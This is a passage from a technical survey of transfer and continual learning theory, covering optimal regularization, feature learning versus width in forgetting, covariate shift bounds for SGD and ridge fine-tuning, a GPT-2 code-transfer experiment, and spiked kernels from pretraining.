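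In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) replace the penalty with early stopping. With $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ per task, the best $\eta k$ falls as $\ln T/T$. The reducible part of the error is of order $\ln T/T$, and the resulting error differs from that of the best ridge penalty by only order $1/T$. They find the same scaling in linear models and small networks on MNIST.

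Both papers suggest tuning on a short sequence and extrapolating, but they extrapolate differently. To go from 10 tasks to 1,000, Karpel and colleagues multiply the penalty by 100, ignoring the logarithm. Karpel and Soudry multiply the step size by 0.03, which corresponds to a penalty about 33 times as strong. In the example above, the formula gives a factor of 39. Karpel and Soudry also find that the scaling appears only after enough tasks, so ten may be too few to tune on.

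### When one penalty for every direction is enough

Many continual learning methods penalise some weights more than others. For a single true function and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Karpel and Soudry prove that the best diagonal penalty is the same for every weight exactly when all the true coefficients are equally far from their starting values. For one task, this is because the best penalty on weight $i$ is proportional to $\tau^2/\delta_i^2$ if the sign of each difference $\delta_i$ between the true coefficient and its starting value is random, so differences of equal size give equal penalties.

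If only a few coefficients need to change, a uniform penalty can be worse than a non-uniform one by an arbitrarily large factor, even after one noiseless task. If we know which coefficients those are, we can give them a very small penalty and the others a very large one. This leaves a regression with few unknowns, which can be solved almost exactly from the data. In tests on MNIST images with artificial labels, the best diagonal penalty did much better than a uniform one when 100 coefficients were 1 and the rest were 0. When all were 1, the uniform penalty was best.

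Karpel and Soudry also consider true coefficients that follow a sine wave over the sequence. The best step size then stays above zero even for infinitely long sequences. This is partly because the error now counts only tasks at the same point in the cycle as the newest one, which favors models that track the changing coefficients.

### Where transfer and retention conflict

The residual $r_t$ and the kernel between the two tasks' inputs determine both how much a new task benefits from earlier training and how much it disturbs earlier predictions. When the residual is small, the model already nearly fits the new task, and training on it changes earlier predictions little. When the kernel between old and new inputs is large, training on either task strongly affects predictions on the other, which helps if the tasks' functions agree and hurts if they don't.

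The best penalty strength can depend on whether the goal is low error on the newest task or low average error over all tasks. In Karpel and colleagues' model with noiseless labels and a long sequence of tasks, training without a penalty gives an expected error of $2(1-\alpha)v$ on the newest task and $2v$ averaged over all tasks. With a very strong penalty and enough tasks, both errors are $v$, since the weights settle at $\bar\theta$. For $\alpha=0.8$, dropping the penalty cuts the newest task's error from $v$ to $0.4v$ but doubles the average. A developer who fine-tunes for one target and discards the source would therefore drop the penalty, while one who must serve every task would keep it. Below $\alpha=0.5$, the very strong penalty gives lower error than no penalty on both measures.

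### Feature learning and width

All of this assumes a fixed kernel. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, derive an equation that does not need the assumption. Let $e_i$ be the label minus the prediction for example $i$. While a network trains on the target task, its loss on the source task changes at the rate

$$-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in T} e_i\,K_t(x_i,x_j)\,e_j .$$

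If source training fitted its labels exactly, every $e_i$ is zero at first, so forgetting starts slowly regardless of the kernel. With feature learning, $K_t$ depends on the whole history of training. Graldi and colleagues track it in an infinitely wide two-layer network by treating hidden units as independent draws from one random process. The statistics of this process and the network's errors determine each other. The computation takes a lot of compute, so they ran it on only 30 MNIST images.

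In Graldi and colleagues' finite networks, a number $\gamma_0$ sets the amount of feature learning, from the kernel regime near 0 to full feature learning at 1. When they trained a residual network on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning always lowered test error. When the classes arrived in successive groups, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold in $\gamma_0$ and then rose steeply, and average accuracy over all tasks was best near $\gamma_0=0.1$. The best value was the same at every width, and the infinite-width calculation on MNIST also gave about 0.1. The sharpness of the threshold may be partly an artefact of the learning rate, which grew as $\gamma_0^2$. They suspect that this is too fast for large $\gamma_0$.

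Their results help explain a disagreement about whether wider networks forget less. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that forgetting on two groups of CIFAR-10 classes hardly depended on width in three types of convolutional network. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found a surprisingly large benefit from width. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, then showed that longer training removes this benefit. According to Graldi and colleagues, width helps only when it pushes the network towards the kernel regime. Their wider networks forgot less under the NTK scaling, but the curves for the wider networks almost coincided under a scaling that keeps feature learning constant. Longer training and larger learning rates change the kernel more, which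 would explain why the benefit disappears.

Ordinary widths are also far from the kernel limit. Wenger and colleagues checked a sufficient condition for a network's gradients to stay nearly constant during training. The condition failed at every width they tried, including $10^7$ hidden units on a problem with 16 examples.

Even where width helps, the returns diminish. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, prove a bound on the change in a network's outputs on an old task. The bound grows linearly with the number of later tasks and falls as $m^{-\beta}$ with width $m$. They assume, based on measurements, that the relative movement of the weights falls at this rate, so the theorem does not explain the power law. Their fitted $\beta$ is 0.31 for rotated MNIST and 0.12 for rotated Fashion-MNIST, so halving the bound would take a network about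 9 times as wide for MNIST and more than 300 times as wide for Fashion-MNIST. In experiments with up to 65,536 units per layer, the gains did level off. The bound tends to zero at infinite width only because each task has its own input and output layers, whereas tasks share an output in Karakida and Akaho's model.

More feature learning can also reduce forgetting when tasks are similar. Graldi and colleagues split TinyImagenet, a dataset of 200 image classes, into tasks of different sizes. With 40 classes per task, forgetting first rose and then fell as $\gamma_0$ increased. At high $\gamma_0$, the features changed a lot during the first task and hardly at all afterwards, so the network then behaved almost like a fixed-kernel model built on those features. In this case, wider networks forgot less and had higher final accuracy. With only two classes per task, the features kept changing at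 every stage.

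## Source and target inputs with different distributions

When both tasks share one true function, source examples are valid evidence about the target, but they may contain very little information about it. Suppose that house prices follow the same linear rule everywhere and that the variance of garden size is 100 times as large among farmhouses as among city flats. With label noise of variance $\tau^2$, estimating the coefficient of a feature from $n$ examples gives a squared error of about $\tau^2/(n\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the feature's variance and the feature is uncorrelated with the others. Estimating the effect of garden size on price to a given accuracy therefore takes 100 times as many flats as farmhouses. Flats are more informative about the effect of living on a high floor, because floor height varies more among them.

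Write $\lambda_{S,i}$ and $\lambda_{T,i}$ for the variances of the source and target inputs along direction $i$, and $\theta$ for the shared coefficients. Assume for simplicity that the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. If the label noise is also equal, a target example is worth $\lambda_{T,i}/\lambda_{S,i}$ source examples in direction $i$. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, prove that this way of counting gives the minimax rate for methods that see both datasets at once, provided that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. Up to constant factors, each direction that is worth estimating adds

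$$\frac{\lambda_{T,i}}{n_T\lambda_{T,i}/\tau_T^2 + n_S\lambda_{S,i}/\tau_S^2}$$

to the target error. The numerator is the weight of that direction in target predictions, and the denominator is the total information about its coefficient. Fine-tuning has access to the source data only through the pretrained weights, so it might do worse than this.

### Stochastic gradient descent in both stages

When the source and target share a linear function, enough source data determine every coefficient whose input varies at all in the source. Much of the older theory of covariate shift is too pessimistic for this case, because it bounds target error by source error plus a fixed amount for the difference between the input distributions, which more source data never reduce. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022)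 derives bounds without the fixed amount for one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for a single step. Training starts from zero and goes through the source examples, then the target examples. In each stage, the step size starts at $\eta_S$ or $\eta_T$ and halves after every $n/\log n$ of the stage's $n$ examples. Most of the movement happens before the first few halvings, so the bounds contain the effective sample sizes $\tilde n_S = n_S/\log n_S$ and $\tilde n_T = n_T/\log n_T$, which are about 1,100 for 10,000 examples.

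The bias is what remains of the initial error after both stages. Its main part is

$$\sum_i \lambda_{T,i}\,\theta_i^2\; p_{S,i}^2\; p_{T,i}^2, \qquad p_{S,i} \approx e^{-\tilde n_S\eta_S\lambda_{S,i}}, \quad p_{T,i} \approx e^{-\tilde n_T\eta_T\lambda_{T,i}},$$

where $p_{S,i}$ and $p_{T,i}$ are the fractions of the error in coefficient $i$ that each stage leaves in place. (The exponents are correct up to a factor of about 2.) The random order of the inputs adds further bias terms, which behave like extra label noise.

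The variance comes from the label noise and is of order

$$\tau^2\Big(\frac{D_S}{\tilde n_S} + \frac{D_T}{\tilde n_T}\Big), \qquad D_T = \sum_i \min\{1,\,(\tilde n_T\eta_T\lambda_{T,i})^2\},$$

$$D_S = \sum_i p_{T,i}^2\;\frac{\lambda_{T,i}}{\lambda_{S,i}}\;\min\{1,\,(\tilde n_S\eta_S\lambda_{S,i})^2\}.$$

$D_T$ and $D_S$ are effective dimensions. $D_T$ roughly counts the directions that fine-tuning learns, those with $\lambda_{T,i}$ above $1/(\tilde n_T\eta_T)$. In $D_S$, each direction that pretraining learned counts as $\lambda_{T,i}/\lambda_{S,i}$, the number of source examples that one target example is worth there. The factor $p_{T,i}^2$ removes the source noise that fine-tuning overwrites. If a target example is worth 100 source examples in some direction, that direction adds $100\tau^2/\tilde n_S$ to the error if fine-tuning doesn't change it and about $\tau^2/\tilde n_T$ if fine-tuning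 learns it again. The step size $\eta_T$ determines which happens, but only by setting a threshold on target variance, so fine-tuning can't relearn a low-variance direction without also relearning every direction of higher variance.

Wu, Zou and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the same algorithm. It matches the upper bound up to constants when the covariance matrices share eigenvectors and the signal is at most a constant multiple of the noise, both at the start and after pretraining. The constants are large, and in the proofs the upper and lower bounds on the variance differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The theory therefore describes how the error scales with the amount of data but gives little information about its size.

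### When the square of the target sample size is enough

How many source examples, with no fine-tuning at all, match a given number of target examples? According to Wu, Zou and colleagues, pretraining matches the error of training on $n_T$ target examples, up to a constant factor, if

$$\tilde n_S \;\ge\; \frac{4\,\tilde n_T^2}{\alpha D_T}\;\max_i \frac{\lambda_{T,i}}{\lambda_{S,i}} .$$

The maximum covers only the directions that target training would learn. For Gaussian inputs, $\alpha$ is 3. If the source inputs vary at least as much as the target inputs in each of these directions, about $n_T^2$ source examples are enough.

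The square comes from how the proof controls source noise. A source step size of order $D_T/\tilde n_T$ limits the variance to that of target training, whatever the source spectrum is. How much the initial error shrinks depends on the product of step size and sample size, so pretraining with steps about $\tilde n_T$ times smaller requires about $\tilde n_T$ times as many steps.

With Gaussian inputs, $\tilde n_T = 1000$, $D_T = 10$ and a maximum ratio of 1, the condition requires an effective source size of about 133,000. If the two input distributions were identical, 1,000 would be enough, because source and target examples would be interchangeable. The square is sufficient for many spectra at once, but the paper does not show that it is necessary for any of them.

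Fine-tuning on some target data relaxes the condition because it quickly corrects the directions of highest target variance, which the source data then no longer have to cover. Suppose the aim is to match target training with $\tilde n_T = 10{,}000$ and $D_T = 100$, and the target variances sum to 1. With an effective 5,000 target examples for fine-tuning, the maximum no longer includes directions with a target variance above about 0.18. More target data lower this threshold.

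### An example that needs both datasets

Wu, Zou and colleagues construct a problem on which fine-tuning needs far less data than either stage alone. The problem depends on a small number $\epsilon$, which is also the error to reach. The version below uses $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and noise of variance 1.

| Direction | True coefficient | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $10^{-12}$ | 1 |
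| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,999 others | 0 | 0 | 0.001 each |

With target data alone, gradient descent learns the first coefficient quickly but not the second. Leaving the second unlearned adds 0.001 to the error, a thousand times the permitted amount, so training has to learn it. The other 1,999 directions have the same target variance as the second, so gradient descent fits noise in them as fast as it learns the second coefficient. The noise adds about $2000/n_T$ to the error in total, so training on target data alone needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-1.5} = 10^9$ examples.

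The second coefficient can be learned quickly from source data alone, but the first cannot. The first coefficient's input has a variance of $10^{-12}$, so its weight needs about $\epsilon^{-2} = 10^{12}$ steps to move from 0 to 1. The paper gives this figure as necessary, but its variance bound implies a much larger one. The squared error in a coefficient learned from such an input is about $10^{12}/n_S$, which reaches $10^{-6}$ only with $10^{18}$ examples.

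With both datasets, about $10^7$ source examples and $2\times10^8$ target examples are enough, ignoring constants. Pretraining with a step size of about 1 learns the second coefficient and hardly changes the first weight. Fine-tuning with a step size of about $10^{-6}$ then corrects the first weight, but over the whole stage it changes the weights of the low-variance directions by only a few per cent of their error. The second weight therefore keeps its pretrained value, and the other 1,999 stay near zero.

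At this $\epsilon$, fine-tuning reduces the target data needed by only a factor of 5, which the neglected constants could offset. The reduction grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, reaching a factor of about 1,300 at $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$. The example also favours fine-tuning because training starts with all coefficients at zero, and the 1,999 that the source data contain no information about happen to have a true value of zero. If their true values were not zero, the small step size would leave their errors in place.

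The paper's simulations vary the match between the two covariance matrices more gradually. The problems have 200 dimensions. The target variances are $i^{-1.5}$ and the source variances are $i^{-2}$, except that the $k$ largest source variances are in reverse order, so the direction with the largest target variance has a source variance of only $1/k^2$. The first $k$ true coefficients are 1, and the later ones are $1/i$. Wu, Zou and colleagues pretrained on 5,000 source examples, tuned all step sizes and averaged over 20 runs.

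The second column of the table gives the average of $\lambda_{T,i}/\lambda_{S,i}$ over the first $k$ directions, calculated from the formula for $D_S$. The third column gives 5,000 divided by that average.

| $k$ | Source examples worth one target example | Target examples worth 5,000 source examples | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 760 | Pretraining alone matched target training |
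| 10 | 15 | 330 | Pretraining alone was clearly worse, but a little fine-tuning closed the gap |
| 20 | 35 | 140 | Fine-tuning needed nearly as much target data as training from zero |

The calculation considers only label noise, but it orders the three cases correctly. With the best step size, fine-tuning is never worse than pretraining alone, because a step size of zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged. But at $k=20$, fine-tuning had almost no advantage over ignoring the source data.

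### Ridge regression in both stages

Shabanzadeh and colleagues study when fine-tuning makes error fall at a faster rate, rather than only reducing the constant factor. They analyse the two-stage ridge regression described earlier, with the target penalty centred on the source estimate. They approximate its target error with a deterministic equivalent, a formula that depends on the covariances, sample sizes, noise levels and penalties but not on the random data.

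With a shared function and shared eigenvectors, the formula can use $\gamma$ and the unlearned fractions $q_i$ from the section on average error. With a ridge penalty of strength $\mu$, the constant $\kappa$ in $q_i$ now solves $\sum_i(1-q_i) = n(1-\mu/\kappa)$. The target error is then close to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma_T}\sum_i \lambda_{T,i}\,q_{T,i}^2\Big[q_{S,i}^2\theta_i^2 + \frac{(1-q_{S,i})^2}{n_S\lambda_{S,i}}\cdot\frac{\tau_S^2+U_S}{1-\gamma_S}\Big] + \frac{\gamma_T}{1-\gamma_T}\,\tau_T^2 ,$$

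$$U_S = \sum_j \lambda_{S,j}\,q_{S,j}^2\,\theta_j^2 .$$

The bracket is the expected squared error of the pretrained coefficient. Its first term is the part that source training did not learn. Its second term is random error from label noise and from unlearned components, which add $U_S$ to the noise. Fine-tuning multiplies the coefficient's squared error by $q_{T,i}^2$ and adds its own noise.

### Where both datasets improve the rate

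To obtain rates, Shabanzadeh and colleagues work in infinitely many dimensions, let the variances fall as powers of $k$, $\lambda_{S,k} = k^{-a}$ and $\lambda_{T,k} = k^{-b}$, and set $n_S = n_T^{\omega}$. They also assume that coefficient $k$ contributes $\lambda_{T,k}\theta_k^2 = k^{-1-2br}$ to the variance of the target labels, where $r$ is half the relative smoothness defined in the section on error rates.

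If $b > a$, target inputs vary less than source inputs in all directions but the first, and the difference grows with $k$. The target data contain more information about coefficient $k$ only if $n_T k^{-b} > n_S k^{-a}$, which means that $k$ is below

$$K = \Big(\frac{n_T}{n_S}\Big)^{1/(b-a)} .$$

A good method should therefore learn about $K$ coefficients from the target data and take the rest from the source model. The first group costs about $K/n_T$ in noise. The second costs $\sum_{k>K} k^{a-b}/n_S$, which is of the same order if $b-a>1$. Substituting $n_S = n_T^\omega$ gives an error of order

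$$n_T^{-(b-a-1+\omega)/(b-a)} .$$

For $a = 2$, $b = 6$, $r = 0.6$ and $n_S = n_T^{0.75}$, the exponent is $3.75/4 \approx 0.94$ with transfer, $2br/(1+2br) = 7.2/8.2 \approx 0.88$ from target data alone and 0.75 from source data alone. With a million target examples, about 32,000 source examples and all constants set to 1, the errors are $2.4\times10^{-6}$ with transfer, $5.4\times10^{-6}$ from target data alone and $3.2\times10^{-5}$ from source data alone. Here $K$ is 2.4, so the target data improve only the first two or three coefficients.

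The next table shows how the best exponent depends on $\omega$ for the same spectra.

| $\omega$ | Target data alone | Source data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Using both datasets improves the rate only when $\omega$ is between $1-(b-a)/(1+2br)$ (0.51 here) and 1. Below that range, $K$ exceeds the number of coefficients that target training would learn anyway, so the source data do not affect the rate. Above it, the source data contain more information than the target data about every coefficient, and fine-tuning can improve only the constant. If $b-a \le 1$, which includes every case where the source spectrum falls faster than the target spectrum, the better of the two datasets gives the best rate by itself.

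The rate therefore improves only if the source sample grows more slowly than the target sample. Usual pretraining is the opposite, with far more source data than target data. In that case, under the model, source data alone reach the best rate when $b-a>1$, but this result relies heavily on the assumption that the source and target share the same function. If the functions differed at all, more source data could not reduce the error below the contribution of that difference, and target data would be needed to remove it.

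### What holds for the actual error

Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that no method can beat the minimax exponents in the table, even with both datasets. It is less certain whether ridge fine-tuning reaches the middle range of these exponents. Shabanzadeh and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen penalties, the deterministic equivalent falls at the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. They also bound the difference between the equivalent and the actual error, but one term of that bound is not proportional to the equivalent and could in principle exceed it. They therefore expect, but do not prove, that the actual error of ridge regression falls at the same rate. In simulations with 50,000 dimensions, the measured errors closely followed both the formula and the predicted slopes, which supports this expectation.

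The proof is complete when the second stage is instead one-pass stochastic gradient descent on the target data, following ridge regression on the source data. The actual expected error then falls with the exponent $(b-a-1+\omega)/(b-a)$, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound is proved by applying the theorem of Wu, Zou and colleagues to the pretrained start. Fine-tuning can therefore match the exponent of methods that keep the source data.

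Both results assume a well-tuned second stage. The best target penalty is of order $n_T^{1-b(1-\omega)/(b-a)}$, or $n_T^{0.625}$ in the example. The best step size also depends on both spectra and both sample sizes. In practice, a developer would have to choose the penalty and step size by validation on target data.

Shabanzadeh and colleagues also tested the deterministic equivalent on the leading principal components of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with labels from an artificial linear rule. The formula predicted the shape of the error curve, including a peak where the number of features equals the number of examples. It was within 3.5% of the measured error for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, but less accurate for the images, especially with weak penalties. This experiment does not test covariate shift, because the source and target images came from the same pool.

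### An experiment with GPT-2

Shabanzadeh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-weight language model. The source data were educational web pages, and the target data were Python code. Target training used 2 million to 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At the smallest target size, the source model had trained on seven times as many tokens. As the target data grew, the source data either stayed fixed or grew in proportion to the target size raised to the power 0.75, 1 or 1.25.

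With a fixed source dataset, fine-tuning gave a lower loss than training from random weights when target data were scarce, but the gap gradually closed as the target dataset grew. When both datasets grew, the loss after one pass over the target data fell faster with fine-tuning than with training on either dataset alone, at least at the smaller target sizes. Most of this advantage in rate depended on short training, and it weakened when the number of passes over the target data was chosen by validation.

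The result agrees with the theory that the growth of the source data affects how fast the target loss falls, but it does not confirm the specific condition for a gain. In every run with growing source data, source tokens always outnumbered target tokens by at least 2.9 to 1. At those ratios, target data could not have improved the rate in the linear model with equal noise and the spectra above. The measured slopes also differ from the theoretical exponents because they describe the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. Web pages and Python differ in more than their inputs, since the same few words can have different likely continuations in each. Wu, Chen and colleagues report a related result, that training on suitable mixtures of two text sources made the target loss fall faster than training on either source alone.

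### How strongly to regularise source training

In the power-law model, a source penalty of order $n_S^{1-a}$ gives the best rate for every target spectrum where transfer improves the rate. A developer could therefore train one source model and reuse it for many targets, adjusting only the second stage.

This penalty is very weak, about 0.00003 with $a = 2$ and 32,000 source examples, and the source model fits noise in roughly as many directions as there are examples. Its error on the source task does not tend to zero as $n_S$ grows. This noise raises the target error only slightly, because noise in direction $k$ contributes $\lambda_{T,k}/\lambda_{S,k} = k^{-4}$ times as much to the target error as to the source error.

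Shabanzadeh and colleagues note that other penalties may be equally good. In the running example, their formulas imply that every source penalty between about $n_S^{-1}$ and $n_S^{0.51}$ gives the exponent 0.938. Ignoring constants, this range runs from 0.00003 to 190, and only its upper end depends on the target. The best penalty for the source task, of order $n_S^{0.52}$, is slightly too strong and gives 0.932. Because a rate ignores constants, the theory does not determine which penalty in the range gives the lowest error.

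Hedges, as described earlier, finds instead that the best source penalty depends on the alignment $\rho$ between the two coefficient vectors. The reason is easiest to see from an identity. In that model all eigenvalues are equal, so the source estimate $\hat\theta_S$ affects the target error only through its squared distance from $\theta_T$. If $\hat\theta_S$ equals $x\,\theta_S$ on average, then

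$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_S-\theta_T\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_S-\theta_S\|^2 + 2x\,(1-\rho)\,\|\theta_S\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source task. A stronger penalty reduces $x$, which lowers the second term if $\rho<1$ and raises it if $\rho>1$. This explains the switch at $\rho = 1$ from a stronger to a weaker penalty than the source task needs. The target sample size and target noise do not appear, so they don't affect the choice. (Hedges's own proof replaces the average of a squared matrix with the square of its average, which overstates the source noise. The identity leads to the same conclusion without that step.)

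The two papers do not contradict each other. When the tasks share a function, $\rho = 1$, and the best source penalty in Hedges's model is then also the same for every target. The papers differ on how strong that penalty should be. With equal eigenvalues, source noise harms the target task as much as the source task, so transfer needs as much regularization as the source task does. In the power-law model, the target inputs barely vary in the noisiest directions, so regularization matters much less. Hedges also calculates the exact minimum error for a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, whereas many penalties can give the same rate.

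If the functions differ, the universality result no longer applies, and the scale of the source coefficients matters again. Network measurements so far match Hedges's prediction for $\rho<1$ more closely. Hedges trained small networks to classify technical topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, then fine-tuned them on non-technical topics. Source accuracy was highest at a weight decay of about $10^{-5}$, and target accuracy at about $10^{-3}$. The latter value lies inside the range tested, unlike the best values for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Shabanzadeh and colleagues also cite evidence from language models that stronger weight decay in pretraining can improve later performance even when it raises the pretraining loss. The earlier caveat about weight decay and learned features applies to both results.

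## Pretrained features as a new kernel

Pretraining with feature learning changes a network's kernel as well as its function, so the target task begins with a different set of easy and hard directions. Suppose that a linear source task has coefficients $s = (0.8, 0.6)$ and that source training has changed the kernel from $x\cdot x'$ to

$$K(x,x') = x\cdot x' + 4\,(s\cdot x)(s\cdot x').$$

Let the target function be $-2$ times the source function, with coefficients $(-1.6, -1.2)$, and let the only target example be $(1,0)$ with label $-1.6$. Kernel regression from zero gives the weights $(-1.6, 0)$ with the original kernel and $(-1.6, -0.86)$ with the new kernel. The new kernel moves the second weight most of the way to its true value, even though the second input is zero in the only example. Starting from the source function and keeping the original kernel gives $(-1.6, 0.6)$, where the second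 weight has the wrong sign.

A very wide network acquires a kernel like this only under a scaling that preserves feature learning. Yang and Hu illustrate this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors of US cities and states form separate groups in their infinite-width limit with feature learning, but are essentially random in the NTK limit.

### A wide network that still learns features

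Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, build a theory of transfer on such a limit. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma m}\sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,\sigma(h_j(x)), \qquad h_j(x) = \frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

where the number $\gamma$ is called the richness. The sum divided by $m$ is an average over hidden units, and this average has to reach $\gamma$ times the label. With $\gamma = 0.01$, tiny changes in each unit are enough, the features stay almost fixed, and training is in the kernel regime. With $\gamma = 1$, a typical unit has to change by an amount comparable to its initial size, however many units there are. The source stage has richness $\gamma_1$ and the target stage $\gamma_2$, and the learning rate in each stage is proportional to $m\gamma^2$.

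As in Graldi and colleagues' calculation, the units become independent draws from one random process as $m$ grows. Each starts with a standard normal output weight $z$ and Gaussian values $h(x)$ whose covariance is $x\cdot x'/d$. Under gradient flow, a unit then follows

$$\frac{dh(x)}{dt} = \gamma\sum_i e_i\, z\,\sigma'(h(x_i))\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{d}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma\sum_i e_i\,\sigma(h(x_i)),$$

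where $e_i$ is the label minus the prediction for example $i$. During source training the sum covers the source examples and $\gamma=\gamma_1$. Afterwards it covers the target examples and $\gamma=\gamma_2$. The units influence one another only through the errors $e_i$, so Lauditi and colleagues can solve the equations by simulating 50,000 sample units.

In a two-layer network, source training affects target training only through the final joint distribution of $h$ and $z$. In deeper networks, target training depends on the whole history of source training, which makes the equations much harder to solve.

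The paper uses "fine-tuning" for target training on a fixed pretrained kernel. The name used below is training on frozen features. The hidden layer keeps its pretrained weights, the output starts at zero, and only the output weights train. The source function itself is discarded, so any benefit has to come from the kernel

$$K(x,x') = \big\langle \sigma(h(x))\,\sigma(h(x'))\big\rangle ,$$

where the brackets denote the average over units.

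### A spike along the source direction

For a linear network, $\sigma(h)=h$, the effect on target error has a simple formula. Assume the inputs are Gaussian with all variances equal to 1, and $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ have length 1. Their inner product $\rho$ is the alignment of the tasks, the same quantity as the correlation in Karakida and Akaho's model. Let $W$ be the matrix of hidden weights and $z$ the vector of output weights. We drop the factor $1/\sqrt d$ from the network, so the richness $\gamma_1$ below is $\sqrt d$ times the one above. The kernel is $x^\top M x'$ with $M = W^\top W/m$, and the network's coefficients are $\hat\theta_S = W^\top z/(\gamma_1 m)$.

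A conservation law determines $M$. Gradient flow leaves the matrix $C = (WW^\top - zz^\top)/m$ unchanged. In a very wide network, the columns of $W$ and the vector $z$ start out nearly orthogonal, each with squared length $m$, so the eigenvalues of $C$ are 1, $-1$ and 0. Hence $C^3 = C$ throughout training. Writing this equation out in terms of $W$ and $z$ gives

$$M^2 = I + \gamma_1^2\,\hat\theta_S\hat\theta_S^\top .$$

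With ample source data, $\hat\theta_S = \theta_S$, and the positive square root is

$$M = I + \chi\,\theta_S\theta_S^\top, \qquad \chi = \sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2} - 1 .$$

The kernel's eigenvalue is $1+\chi$ along the source coefficients and still 1 in every other direction. Lauditi and colleagues take this spiked form from earlier work on feature learning. A spike of strength $\chi = 4$ requires a richness of about 4.9.

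They derive the target error with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the interacting variables of a large system with one typical variable in a random environment. The single-task learning curve from the section on average error gives the same answer more quickly. One spike among $d$ directions hardly affects the constant $\kappa$, which stays at $d - n_T$. The fraction that target training leaves unlearned is then $1-n_T/d$ in an ordinary direction and $(1-n_T/d)/(1+\chi n_T/d)$ along the spike. The target function has a squared component of $\rho^2$ along the spike and $1-\rho^2$ elsewhere, so for noiseless labels the excess risk is

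$$\Big(1-\frac{n_T}{d}\Big)\Big[\,1-\rho^2+\frac{\rho^2}{(1+\chi\, n_T/d)^2}\Big].$$

With $\chi=4$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $n_T/d = 0.25$, the bracket is $0.36 + 0.64/4 = 0.52$ and the error is 0.39. From a random start, where $\chi=0$, it is 0.75. As $\chi$ goes to infinity, the last term vanishes and the error tends to

$$\Big(1-\frac{n_T}{d}\Big)(1-\rho^2),$$

which is 0.27 in the example.

A strong spike helps most when target data are scarce. The part of the target function along the spike is mostly learned once $n_T$ is a few times $d/\chi$. With $d=1000$, $\chi=100$ and $\rho=0.8$, the error after 30 target examples is 0.39, compared with 0.97 from a random start.

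The formula contains only $\rho^2$, so the error doesn't depend on the sign of the alignment. Carrying over the source function while keeping the kernel the same gives an error of $2(1-\rho)(1-n_T/d)$, which depends strongly on the sign. The table compares the two errors for $n_T/d=0.25$, where training from zero gives an error of 0.75.

| $\rho$ | Source function, original kernel | Spike of 4, zero function | Infinite spike, zero function |
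|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −0.8 | 2.70 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Carrying over the function can be better than a moderate spike when the tasks are closely related, but it does harm when they are weakly related or opposite, whereas the spike does not. The last column has the same factor, $1-\rho^2$, as a source function scaled by $\rho$. With a strong spike, however, the model learns the scale, including its sign, from the target data, because the scale is the easiest thing to learn.

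These gains depend on training only the output weights. This differs from training the whole network with $\gamma_2$ close to zero, although Lauditi and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. If the hidden weights also move, the NTK includes their gradients, which add $(1+\chi)\,x\cdot x'$ to the kernel. After rescaling, the spike's strength is only $\chi/(2+\chi)$, which never exceeds 1. For $\chi=4$, with the output again starting at zero, the error in the example rises from 0.39 to 0.62. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers also keeps the source function, and the next section analyses this combination.

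### Limited source data

When $n_S$ is comparable to $d$, source training finds only a noisy version of $\theta_S$. Lauditi and colleagues write the resulting kernel matrix as

$$M = I + c_2\,\theta_S\theta_S^\top + c_1\big(u\,\theta_S^\top + \theta_S u^\top\big) + c_3\,uu^\top ,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, orthogonal to $\theta_S$, that comes from the accidents of the source sample. If the source and target functions are identical, the target error is

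$$\Big(1-\frac{n_T}{d}\Big)\,\frac{(1+c_3\nu)^2+c_1^2\nu^2}{\big[(1+c_2\nu)(1+c_3\nu)-c_1^2\nu^2\big]^2}, \qquad \nu=\frac{n_T}{d}.$$

A larger $c_2$ lowers the error, while a larger $c_1$ raises it by turning the easy direction away from the signal. For $c_1=1$, $c_2=c_3=0$ and $\nu=0.25$, the error is 21% higher than with a random start. The paper concludes that limited source data can cause negative transfer.

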